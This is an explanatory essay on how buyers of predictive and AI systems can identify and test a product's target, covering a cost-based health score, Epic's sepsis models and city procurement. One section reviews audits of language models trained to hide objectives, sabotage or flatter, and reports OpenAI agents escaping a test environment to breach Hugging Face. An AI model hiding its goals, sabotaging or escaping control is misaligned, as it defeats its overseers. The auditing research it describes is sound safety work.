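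Vendors have a much stronger case for withholding a model's weights, the numbers set by training, than for withholding the definition of its target. A competitor with the weights could copy the product, but the target definition usually reveals far less. The developers of the GRAD score published its target definition, and the company has still kept the current weights secret. There will be exceptions, such as a vendor whose main advantage is a better proxy than its rivals use. Dependence on suppliers is a more serious obstacle to disclosure, but a vendor can at least name the supplier and explain what the vendor itself changed and how it tested the result.

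Kuehnert and colleagues argue that even poor answers are useful if buyers treat them as the start of a conversation. One vendor wrote that the conditions in which its product did badly "totally depend on the use case". An agency could reply by describing its own use and asking again. Another vendor relied on mandatory human review to deal with bias, so an agency could ask who does the reviewing and what they look at. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that had answered imperfectly but as well as it could, because it trusted the city not to use the sheet as a trap.

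The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes mostly from interviews with people who had already joined a coalition that encourages disclosure, and the researchers did not measure whether follow-up questions produced better information. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and they expect that governments will need independent audits, pilots or tests as well as conversation.

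### Inferring the target from outputs

If the vendor won't name the target, a buyer with good records can look for it. An accurate score *S* should be well calibrated for its target *Y*:

E[*Y* | *S* = *s*] = *s*

The buyer can get scores for past cases and compare them with several outcomes it already records. In this invented example, a college has bought a score that its vendor calls "attrition risk".

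| Score | Left before the next term | Left within a year | No degree after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 11% | 27% |
| 30% | 13% | 29% | 52% |
| 50% | 26% | 51% | 71% |

All three outcomes become more common as the score rises, so the score might have a respectable AUC for each. But only the middle column matches the scores, which suggests that the vendor trained the model to predict leaving within a year.

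The match could be a coincidence. If students at this college leave half as often as those in the training data, the scores will be too high for the real target and may fit another outcome. The comparison also fails if the vendor has converted the probabilities to another scale, as with the GRAD score.

A different comparison works on any scale that keeps the order of the probabilities. The college takes students with the same score and splits them by something the model uses, such as full-time or part-time study. If the model predicts its target well, the score already reflects everything that this input reveals about the target:

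E[*Y* | *S*, *X*] = E[*Y* | *S*]

So full-time and part-time students with the same score should be about equally likely to have the target outcome, even if they differ in other outcomes. No model is perfect, but the outcome with the smallest differences across many such comparisons is the best candidate for the target. A similar comparison by race exposed the problem with the hospital score that predicted costs.

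Buyers should use cases from before staff began acting on the scores. If a college helps the students it flags as likely to drop out, and some stay as a result, the scores will seem to overstate the risk of dropping out. A buyer cannot identify a target it doesn't record, or separate two outcomes that nearly always occur together, but it can establish which of its recorded outcomes the score follows most closely. That may matter more than the vendor's intention for deciding how to use the current version, although the vendor's intention will shape the next one.

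### Varying the inputs

When a system chooses actions instead of giving scores, changing one input at a time can help distinguish between possible objectives. In the earlier example of three loan applicants, a lender whose records showed a 35% risk that applicant C would default chose A and B, whether it wanted the fewest defaults or the most profit. Suppose a tester resubmits C's application at a higher interest rate, which raises the profit on a repaid loan from 300 to 400. C's expected profit becomes 0.65 × 400 − 0.35 × 600 = 50, more than A's 27.2. A lender that wants the most profit switches to B and C, while one that wants the fewest defaults still chooses A and B. The test works only if the higher rate does not change the predicted risk of default.

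With enough queries, a tester can describe a predictive model in detail. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke. They also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, then audited all 32 models three times, using a tool that returned only predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and the formulas it wrote to approximate the models accounted for about 98% of the variation in their outputs.

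It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find there. A buyer would have to check each report. A simpler program, which the researchers wrote with the three kinds of flaw in mind, found all 24.

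However, Liu and Yang had told the auditor which outcome each model predicted. Their experiment shows that an auditor can use queries to learn what a model computes, but not that an auditor can use them to identify the model's target. If two vendors train on different targets and arrive at almost the same function, no set of queries will distinguish their products.

Changing single inputs can also miss bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tested language models on credit-scoring and judicial tasks. The standard method, altering the text, often showed little gender bias, but altering the models' internal signals showed substantial bias in most of them. Adding masculine or feminine names to the text exposed some of the bias that the standard changes had missed, but a tester can never be sure of having tried every word that hints at gender.

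Whether a buyer needs to see inside a product depends on what the buyer wants to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of small classifiers with varying amounts of access, queries and computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals in estimating the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. But access was decisive for detecting a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. These were toy models, but the result suggests that buyers can do some useful tests without seeing trade secrets, provided they can trust that the answers come from the product they are buying.

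### Hidden objectives in language models

A language model usually doesn't give a buyer a single score to compare with past outcomes. The buyer can ask the model what it is optimized for, but the answer may be wrong. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and the rest were not trained to explain it. An AI investigator saw ten decisions from each model and had to predict others.

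When the model's explanations were true, reading them worked at least as well as any tool for inspecting its internals. When they were false or missing, the best tool raised the investigator's accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. A buyer who questions a commercial model will not know whether its explanations are true.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, even in ways that users would not want, and to keep this aim secret. Four teams of human investigators then examined the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three teams found it. Those teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies, and Goyal and colleagues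 cite its failure as evidence that access matters. Because the study used one model and only one team had restricted access, differences in skill or luck could explain part of the result.

AI investigators made it possible to repeat the exercise many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single AI investigator with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many investigators at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that tools for inspecting the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to success. It had developed the investigator using the same exercise, so the investigator may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

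Sheshadri and colleagues widened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or subtle self-promotion. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found flattery and self-promotion this way, because they appear in everyday answers. It rarely identified the behaviour of models that gave researchers from one company, Anthropic, only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. A buyer's staff could easily miss a behaviour like that if none of them belonged to the favoured group.

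The best tools in this study used a second model to produce many varied prompts, then made the target model continue a piece of raw text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer that the investigator had begun. Success rates with these tools were between 51.6% and 58.0%, higher than with any tool that examined the model's internals. This does not necessarily contradict the 2025 result, in which the team without access to the weights failed. None of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, which had been so useful before, and the best ones require kinds of control over the model's input that a finished chat product may not offer.

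The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. On average across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and in 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found similar variation in 163 medical models with planted biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Investigators found the bias about race most often and the one about age least often, and they did best with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Nobody knows which of these artificial models most resembles a commercial product whose objective came from ordinary training.

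Few buyers could expect the access that the successful teams had in 2025. Even outside investigators may not get it after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. They also report that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report.

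For now, buyers of language models depend largely on vendors' own audits. Anthropic tested its procedure in Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated investigator identified three models that the company had trained to sabotage it, and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. But the company had not trained those three models to hide the sabotage, and sabotage is easier to notice than, for example, a slight preference for the vendor's own products.

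## Testing the target against the purpose

Once a buyer knows a product's target, it can check in three steps whether that target suits the job. First, the buyer names the ideal outcome, which is what it would predict if it could measure anything. Second, it names the actual target. Third, it takes people who received equal scores and compares them on the ideal outcome, or on the best available measure of it.

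If *R* is the score, *H* is that measure, and *a* and *b* are two groups of people, a score that treats the groups alike has

E[*H* | *R*, *a*] = E[*H* | *R*, *b*]

at every score, and especially near the cut-off. If *H* measures illness and group *a* is sicker than group *b* at the same score, the score understates the needs of group *a*, however accurately it predicts its own target. A buyer can run this test with a sample of past cases, so *H* may be something too expensive to measure for everyone.

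### A health score that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers buy risk scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are too expensive to offer to everyone. By industry estimates, such scores were applied to about 200 million people a year as of 2019. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used scores. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the score's inputs, outputs and objective, along with the patients' later medical records.

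Ideally, a hospital would pick the patients who would gain most from the programme. No record shows who they are, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the extra care. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and under that assumption the ideal target is health in the coming year. The model's actual target was each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, which it predicted from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs did not include race.

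The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

| Patients with equal scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
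| Costs the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The score was well calibrated for costs in both groups, so a vendor that tested it against that target would have found little wrong. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function, so the result does not depend only on how the researchers counted illnesses.

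The reason is that hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, including transport, work, child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. This is label choice bias, because the target value was lower for one group than for the other at the same level of illness.

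To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year the score was meant to predict. A real score would have to predict those illnesses in advance, so it would probably change the share by less.

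### Retraining the score on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the target. They held back a third of the data to test the models. The first three columns of figures below show what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
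|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so these overall figures give a buyer little reason to reject total costs as a target. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Watson-Daniels and colleagues later found a similar pattern in the synthetic copy of these data.

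Human review did much less to correct the bias than a different target would have done. Doctors could have corrected much of it, because the hospital asked them about every patient above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. The doctors were not solely responsible for the result, because enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended.

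### The case for predicting cost

Cost was a reasonable target for several reasons. The programme exists partly to save money, and the patients with the largest future bills plausibly have the most to gain from it. Insurance claims record costs for every patient in the same unit, whereas health has no single measure. Cost was also the industry's standard target. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar models.

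However, Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about money might therefore do better to predict avoidable costs, which would also select more Black patients.

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients who see doctors less often may have uncounted illnesses. If this is more common among Black patients, the real difference in health at equal scores was larger than the study found.

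After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Both groups then worked together to replace the target with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to include an improved version in a future release.

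It is unclear whether hospitals ever received it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies the product as ImpactPro, from the health services company Optum. The paper counts it among tools still in use and gives its target as health-care costs, but relies on the 2019 study for this. A hospital that licenses such a score should ask what the current version predicts and repeat the comparison on its own patients.

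### Why fewer inputs can do better

Developers usually give a model all the data they have, assuming it will ignore whatever doesn't help. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that this can make predictions worse when the target is a proxy.

Let *Y* be the true outcome and *Y′* the proxy. A simple model predicts the proxy from inputs *X*, and a fuller model also uses another input, *Z*. Let *D* be the amount by which *Z* changes a prediction:

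*D* = E[*Y′* | *X*, *Z*] − E[*Y′* | *X*]

Among people with the same *X*, these changes average zero. Expanding the squares shows that adding *Z* changes the expected squared error, measured against the true outcome, by

E[*D*²] − 2E[*DY*]

The first term is never negative, because any change in the predictions adds error unless it follows the true outcome. The second term measures how closely it does. If the proxy is the true outcome, E[*DY*] equals E[*D*²] and the error falls by E[*D*²], which is why extra inputs normally help. But if *Z* raises the predictions for people whose true outcomes are no higher than those of others with the same *X*, which is the case the theorem covers, E[*DY*] is zero or negative and the error rises. The error rises whenever E[*DY*] is less than half of E[*D*²], so an input can also do harm when its link with the true outcome is positive but weak.

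Suppose a court wants to predict crime and has arrest records. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to get that many arrests there, so that person has probably committed fewer. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But heavy policing makes another arrest more likely, so adding neighbourhood to a model raises that person's predicted risk, which makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

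The researchers tried this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. Because nobody records all crime, they had to simulate future offences under different assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and record, but hurt when they assumed that these people offended more by a large enough margin. Arrest data cannot show which assumption is right, so a developer has to justify the choice of inputs by explaining how the records came about.

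Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran a more direct test using the synthetic health data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other with only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also enrolled more Black patients. Past costs help to predict future costs, but they also reflect past differences in access to care.

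The remedy does not help if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, because more inputs are then better. To find out whether this is so, a developer needs the true outcome for at least some cases, or good reasons for its assumptions.

### A target that records the user's own action

In the health-cost case, the target left out some of what the hospital wanted to know. A target can also include something the user already knows. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

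Ideally, the model would predict sepsis that staff have not yet noticed. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers had in essence trained it to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could score well by issuing warnings about patients whose doctors already suspected one.

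Researchers at the university tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). They used a definition of sepsis closer to the government's and removed scores that came after clinicians had intervened. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those it flagged had sepsis. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (Liu, Raji and colleagues, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

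The Michigan researchers changed both the definition and the timing, so their result doesn't show how much of the fall came from either. Differences between hospitals also mattered. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC across external studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A review by the hospital group Northwell Health found an average of 0.65, according to TechTarget. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

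### The second sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It trains on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted the new version.

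| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The ranges cover the four systems, and the second row uses cut-offs that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The new version was better at every site. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture (a laboratory test for infection), so its predictions did more than repeat what doctors already suspected.

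False alarms were still common. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis.

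The new target still depends partly on what staff do. To apply Sepsis-3 to electronic records, researchers look for organ damage around the time of a suspected infection, and they count an infection as suspected only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. They therefore count a patient whose sepsis nobody treated as not having it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters because the cases that staff miss are the main reason to buy a warning system. Having doctors review a sample of records by hand would help find those cases. The study did not examine whether the new version saved lives.

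The definition of sepsis used in the test can also change the result considerably. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing staff the scores. Its AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, and 0.85 for one that public health agencies use to track sepsis. The model was trained on Sepsis-3, so its AUC was highest for an outcome that was not its target. Its calibration error was lowest for Sepsis-3, although the differences were small. This supports using calibration instead of AUC to infer a model's target from its outputs.

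Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first such test, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop with a different method, so it is still uncertain how much the model depends on doctors' suspicions.

Wang and colleagues report that Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all model after the Michigan study and critical news coverage. But in August 2025, Epic said more than 100 organizations were still using that first version, compared with 95 using the second.

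### Five sources of error in a target

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, set out five ways in which a recorded target can differ from the outcome that matters.

| Source of error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The record differs systematically from what it stands for | Arrests stand in for crimes |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Treatment prevents a complication, so the patient appears to have been at low risk |
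| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Courts learn who misses a hearing only among the defendants they release |
| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of people, so the records represent others poorly | Courts often denied bail to one group, leaving few outcomes to learn from |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome | A social worker opens a case because of something a caller said on the phone |

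Only the first of the five can occur when the decision has no effect on the outcome, as when a model estimates the nutritional content of a meal. But organizations usually buy predictions to change what happens, and then all five can occur. Intervention effects can be especially misleading. Wang and colleagues describe a model that rated asthma patients as less likely to return to hospital. Hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care, where they received better treatment, so a hospital that used the model to ration intensive care could have put them in danger. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind from the care programme.

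Guerdan and colleagues recommend several ways to examine a target, including training a model on one proxy and testing it against others that experts consider reasonable. The retrained health models show why a buyer should do this separately for each group. The cost model did reasonably well on all three outcomes, and the researchers saw its weakness clearly only when they looked at who was in the top group.

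Another is the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare. The buyer assumes that a model predicts its target perfectly and asks what problems would remain. A perfect cost model would still rank Black patients below White patients who were equally ill. A perfect version of the first sepsis model would tell doctors when they were about to recognize sepsis. The test requires no data or access to the product, so a buyer can use it before first meeting a vendor.

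### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues regard a mismatched target as one of several faults in "predictive optimization", their term for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about them based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples, and examined eight in detail, including ImpactPro and tools for bail, hiring and lending. They argue that seven objections apply to all eight.

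Besides the mismatched target, the objections are these:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a judge who sets high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely.
- The people a system scores often differ from those in its training data. One bail tool served some areas where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data.
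- Many social outcomes are hard to predict. A model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing defendants that had access to 137.
- When groups have different rates of an outcome, a calibrated score can't also give them equal rates of false alarms.
- Proper appeals take up staff time, which reduces the savings that vendors promise.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score. Officials rejected a plan to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life partly because it could have discouraged patients from looking after their kidneys.

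Vendors sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the objections undermine all three claims and are hard to remove by redesigning the systems. In their 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and the organizations using the systems should have to justify them. They would require less justification from a private company making minor decisions than from a court deciding whom to detain. In the abstract of the published 2024 paper, they instead wrote that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms".

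The study shows that these problems are common, but not how serious they are in each product. The researchers chose the eight systems for their importance, so the sample is not representative. For more than half of the 56 combinations of system and objection, the evidence was only partial or circumstantial, in some cases because vendors disclosed little.

### Defences of prediction

Wang and colleagues discuss two of the main defences of prediction, which predate the critique. One, made by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2015, is that some decisions need only a forecast. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so a person deciding whether to take one needs to know only the chance of rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem like this, because the best choice nearly always depends on what the intervention would do. The health score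 illustrates their point, since even a perfect forecast of illness would not show which patients the programme could help.

Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang (2022) compared prediction with the rules that agencies would otherwise use. Such rules often have vague goals and crude categories, organized groups can lobby to be included in them, and agencies seldom test whether they work. This comparison gives prediction a stronger defence, because a flawed score may still be better than the alternative. Wang and colleagues accept much of this criticism of rules but argue that simple formulas can often match the accuracy of machine learning, and that agencies could test their rules if they chose to. They also suggest lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard.

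Obermeyer and colleagues are more optimistic about targets, arguing that label bias is fixable. Their 84% reduction shows that a vendor can greatly reduce it without collecting new inputs or changing its training method. Wang and colleagues would answer that some mismatch always remains. Both can be right, so a buyer has to judge whether the remaining mismatch is acceptable for the decision it has to make.

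Liu and colleagues' later working paper, whose many co-authors include all four critics, moves some way towards a common position. It calls for developers and buyers to judge predictive systems as interventions, by what happens to people when an organization uses them. Liu and colleagues report mixed results from systems already in use and recommend comparing a system with what the organization would do without it, as Johnson and Zhang did. In a footnote, they mention economists who argue that the return on public money spent on such tools can be infinite, meaning, in economics, that the benefits come at no net cost to the government. That argument depends partly on an agency being able to reuse a tool built elsewhere, and the first sepsis model shows that a reused tool can perform badly.

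For some buyers, the best alternative may be to help whole schools or neighbourhoods instead of scoring individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues that compares the two approaches. In it, choosing individuals does better only when inequality between the places is low and the budget is high. An agency with little money, whose neediest clients are concentrated in a few places, may not need individual scores.

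## Why buyers seldom control the objective, and what a contract can secure

A buyer that finds a product's target unsuitable will probably ask the vendor to change it, and the vendor will probably refuse. Some refusals only protect the vendor's revenue, but vendors also have practical reasons for rarely giving one client its own objective. The buyer's influence is greatest before it signs, while it can still choose another product.

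### Why a vendor won't change the target for one client

The simplest reason buyers seldom control the objective is that one model serves many clients. If a vendor with 500 clients gave each its own target, it would have to train, test, document and update 500 models. It also cannot change the shared model to suit one client, because clients want different things. One hospital may want a risk score to find the sickest patients, while another wants to find those whose care will cost the most.

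Most buyers also have too few records to train a model of their own. Suppose a college wants to know how often a certain type of student drops out, for example part-time students with low first-term grades. The true rate at this college is 14%. A vendor's pooled data from hundreds of colleges give 10%, with almost no random error, so the pooled figure is wrong by 4 percentage points. If the college uses only its own *n* past students of this type, the typical error of its estimate is

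√(0.14 × 0.86 / *n*)

This is about 7 points with 25 students, 4 points with 75 and 1.7 points with 400. The college's own records therefore give a better estimate only if the college has more than about 75 such students. A model also has to make estimates for many types of students. No school district could match the pooled records behind the GRAD score.

Retraining also makes earlier test results out of date. A published AUC applies to one version of a model, so a hospital that changes the target can no longer rely on that figure. In the United States, a manufacturer may need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it significantly changes software it sells as a medical device, although the agency can approve a plan for certain changes in advance.

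Even a buyer with plenty of data and skilled staff may be unable to change the objective. Licences commonly forbid customers to modify or reverse-engineer the software, and vendors seldom hand over the weights needed to retrain the model.

The vendor may not control the objective either. A company that builds a product on a rented language model can change the instructions it gives the model, but it can't change what the developer trained the model to do. If the developer withdraws that version of the model, the company has to move all its clients to another.

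Vendors can fairly say that a shared model is cheaper, better tested and easier to maintain. The maker of the health score that predicted costs could check it for bias on far more patients than any one hospital has, and could have corrected the target for every customer at once. But a shared model also spreads its mistakes to every customer, as hundreds of hospitals found with the first Epic sepsis model. The vendors' argument is a good reason to refuse to build a separate model for each client, but a much weaker reason to refuse clients a choice of two or three tested targets.

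### How American cities buy AI

Governments spend a lot and have formal purchasing rules, so they might seem well placed to demand more. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities about how those rules work in practice. Five of the cities could not develop AI systems themselves.

In a formal purchase, a city publishes its requirements, staff score the vendors' proposals, the leading vendors demonstrate their products, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. But cities often acquire AI in other ways. Employees can use a free chatbot or pay for a cheap subscription with a city purchasing card. Companies also donate systems, as Palantir did with its predictive policing software in New Orleans. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already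 negotiated. In many of these cases, the city skips the bidding, the negotiation or both, and accepts the vendor's terms as they stand.

Cities exempt small purchases because they use price as a rough measure of risk. Price is a reasonable measure for office furniture but not for AI. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' confidential information to the vendor.

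Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside the formal procurement process. But they did not count purchases, and they recruited participants through their own contacts, mostly in large cities. Their interviews are better evidence that cities acquire AI outside the formal process, and that reforms to formal bidding will miss those acquisitions, than of how much AI cities acquire each way.

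Formal purchases had problems too. Reviewers in IT departments usually checked whether a product was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other software. They did not usually ask whether it predicted the right thing or would work on a population unlike the one in its training data. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers. Staff who did ask for performance figures often could not tell whether the figures were good.

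Cities also had to sign contracts before using the systems, and some employees regretted the terms once a product had caused harm. One city struggling to reach a vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Some vendors were helpful. A seller of autonomous drones disclosed where they were inaccurate, and the city changed its policy to avoid using them there. But the employees described many more refusals. Vendors would not provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups, say whether they would train models on the city's data, or let the city decline new AI features. Some of these features appeared in software that the city already depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but software that a whole administration uses is much harder to give up. The study did not include vendors, who might have described these disputes differently.

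A city's internal rules affected how well it could respond. One technology director cancelled a purchase when the vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary, because city policy required an AI review and did not accept that answer. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A better questionnaire will help little unless someone who reads the answers can stop the purchase.

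### Buying a system means adopting its policies

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that governments make a basic mistake when they buy these systems as if they were ordinary goods. The choice of target, training data and tolerance for error determines how an agency treats people, so an agency that leaves those choices to a vendor lets the vendor make policy.

Mulligan and Bamberger give the example of a system that the US Department of Agriculture used to detect food stamp fraud. In 2002 the department barred several grocery shops that served Muslim East African communities from accepting food stamps. The system had found purchases made minutes apart, payments in whole dollars, and a few households that spent unusually large amounts. All of these had innocent explanations. East African women often shopped in groups of two or three. Families without cars bought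 a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat to freeze, and customers ordered meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. The designers had assumed that fraud looks the same everywhere. Mulligan and Bamberger regard using one model for everybody, instead of separate models for different communities, as a policy choice.

A Wisconsin court used COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing defendants, when it sentenced Eric Loomis. He appealed to the state's highest court, but none of the judges could establish how the tool used gender. The state said the tool compared each offender with a group of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that state officials had ever discussed whether it should do so, and they conclude that the vendor decided.

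American courts can overturn agency policies that are "arbitrary and capricious", meaning the agency lacks adequate reasons for them. Agencies usually also have to publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments. But contracts are exempt from this procedure, and generally only losing bidders can challenge a purchase. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat important design choices as policy, which means getting expert advice, giving reasons and consulting the public. Since few agencies have the necessary skills, they suggest shared teams of specialists. One of their models for these teams was 18F, a federal technology team that the government closed in 2025.

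Mulligan and Bamberger's argument is most convincing for systems that affect people's legal rights and have disputed targets. They don't ask for a public consultation on every spam filter, which would waste time. Their proposal also depends on someone noticing the purchase, which the cities' experience suggests is far from certain. Private buyers have no similar duty to give reasons, although a hospital or landlord that buys a system also adopts a policy by accepting its target.

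### How payment terms create an objective

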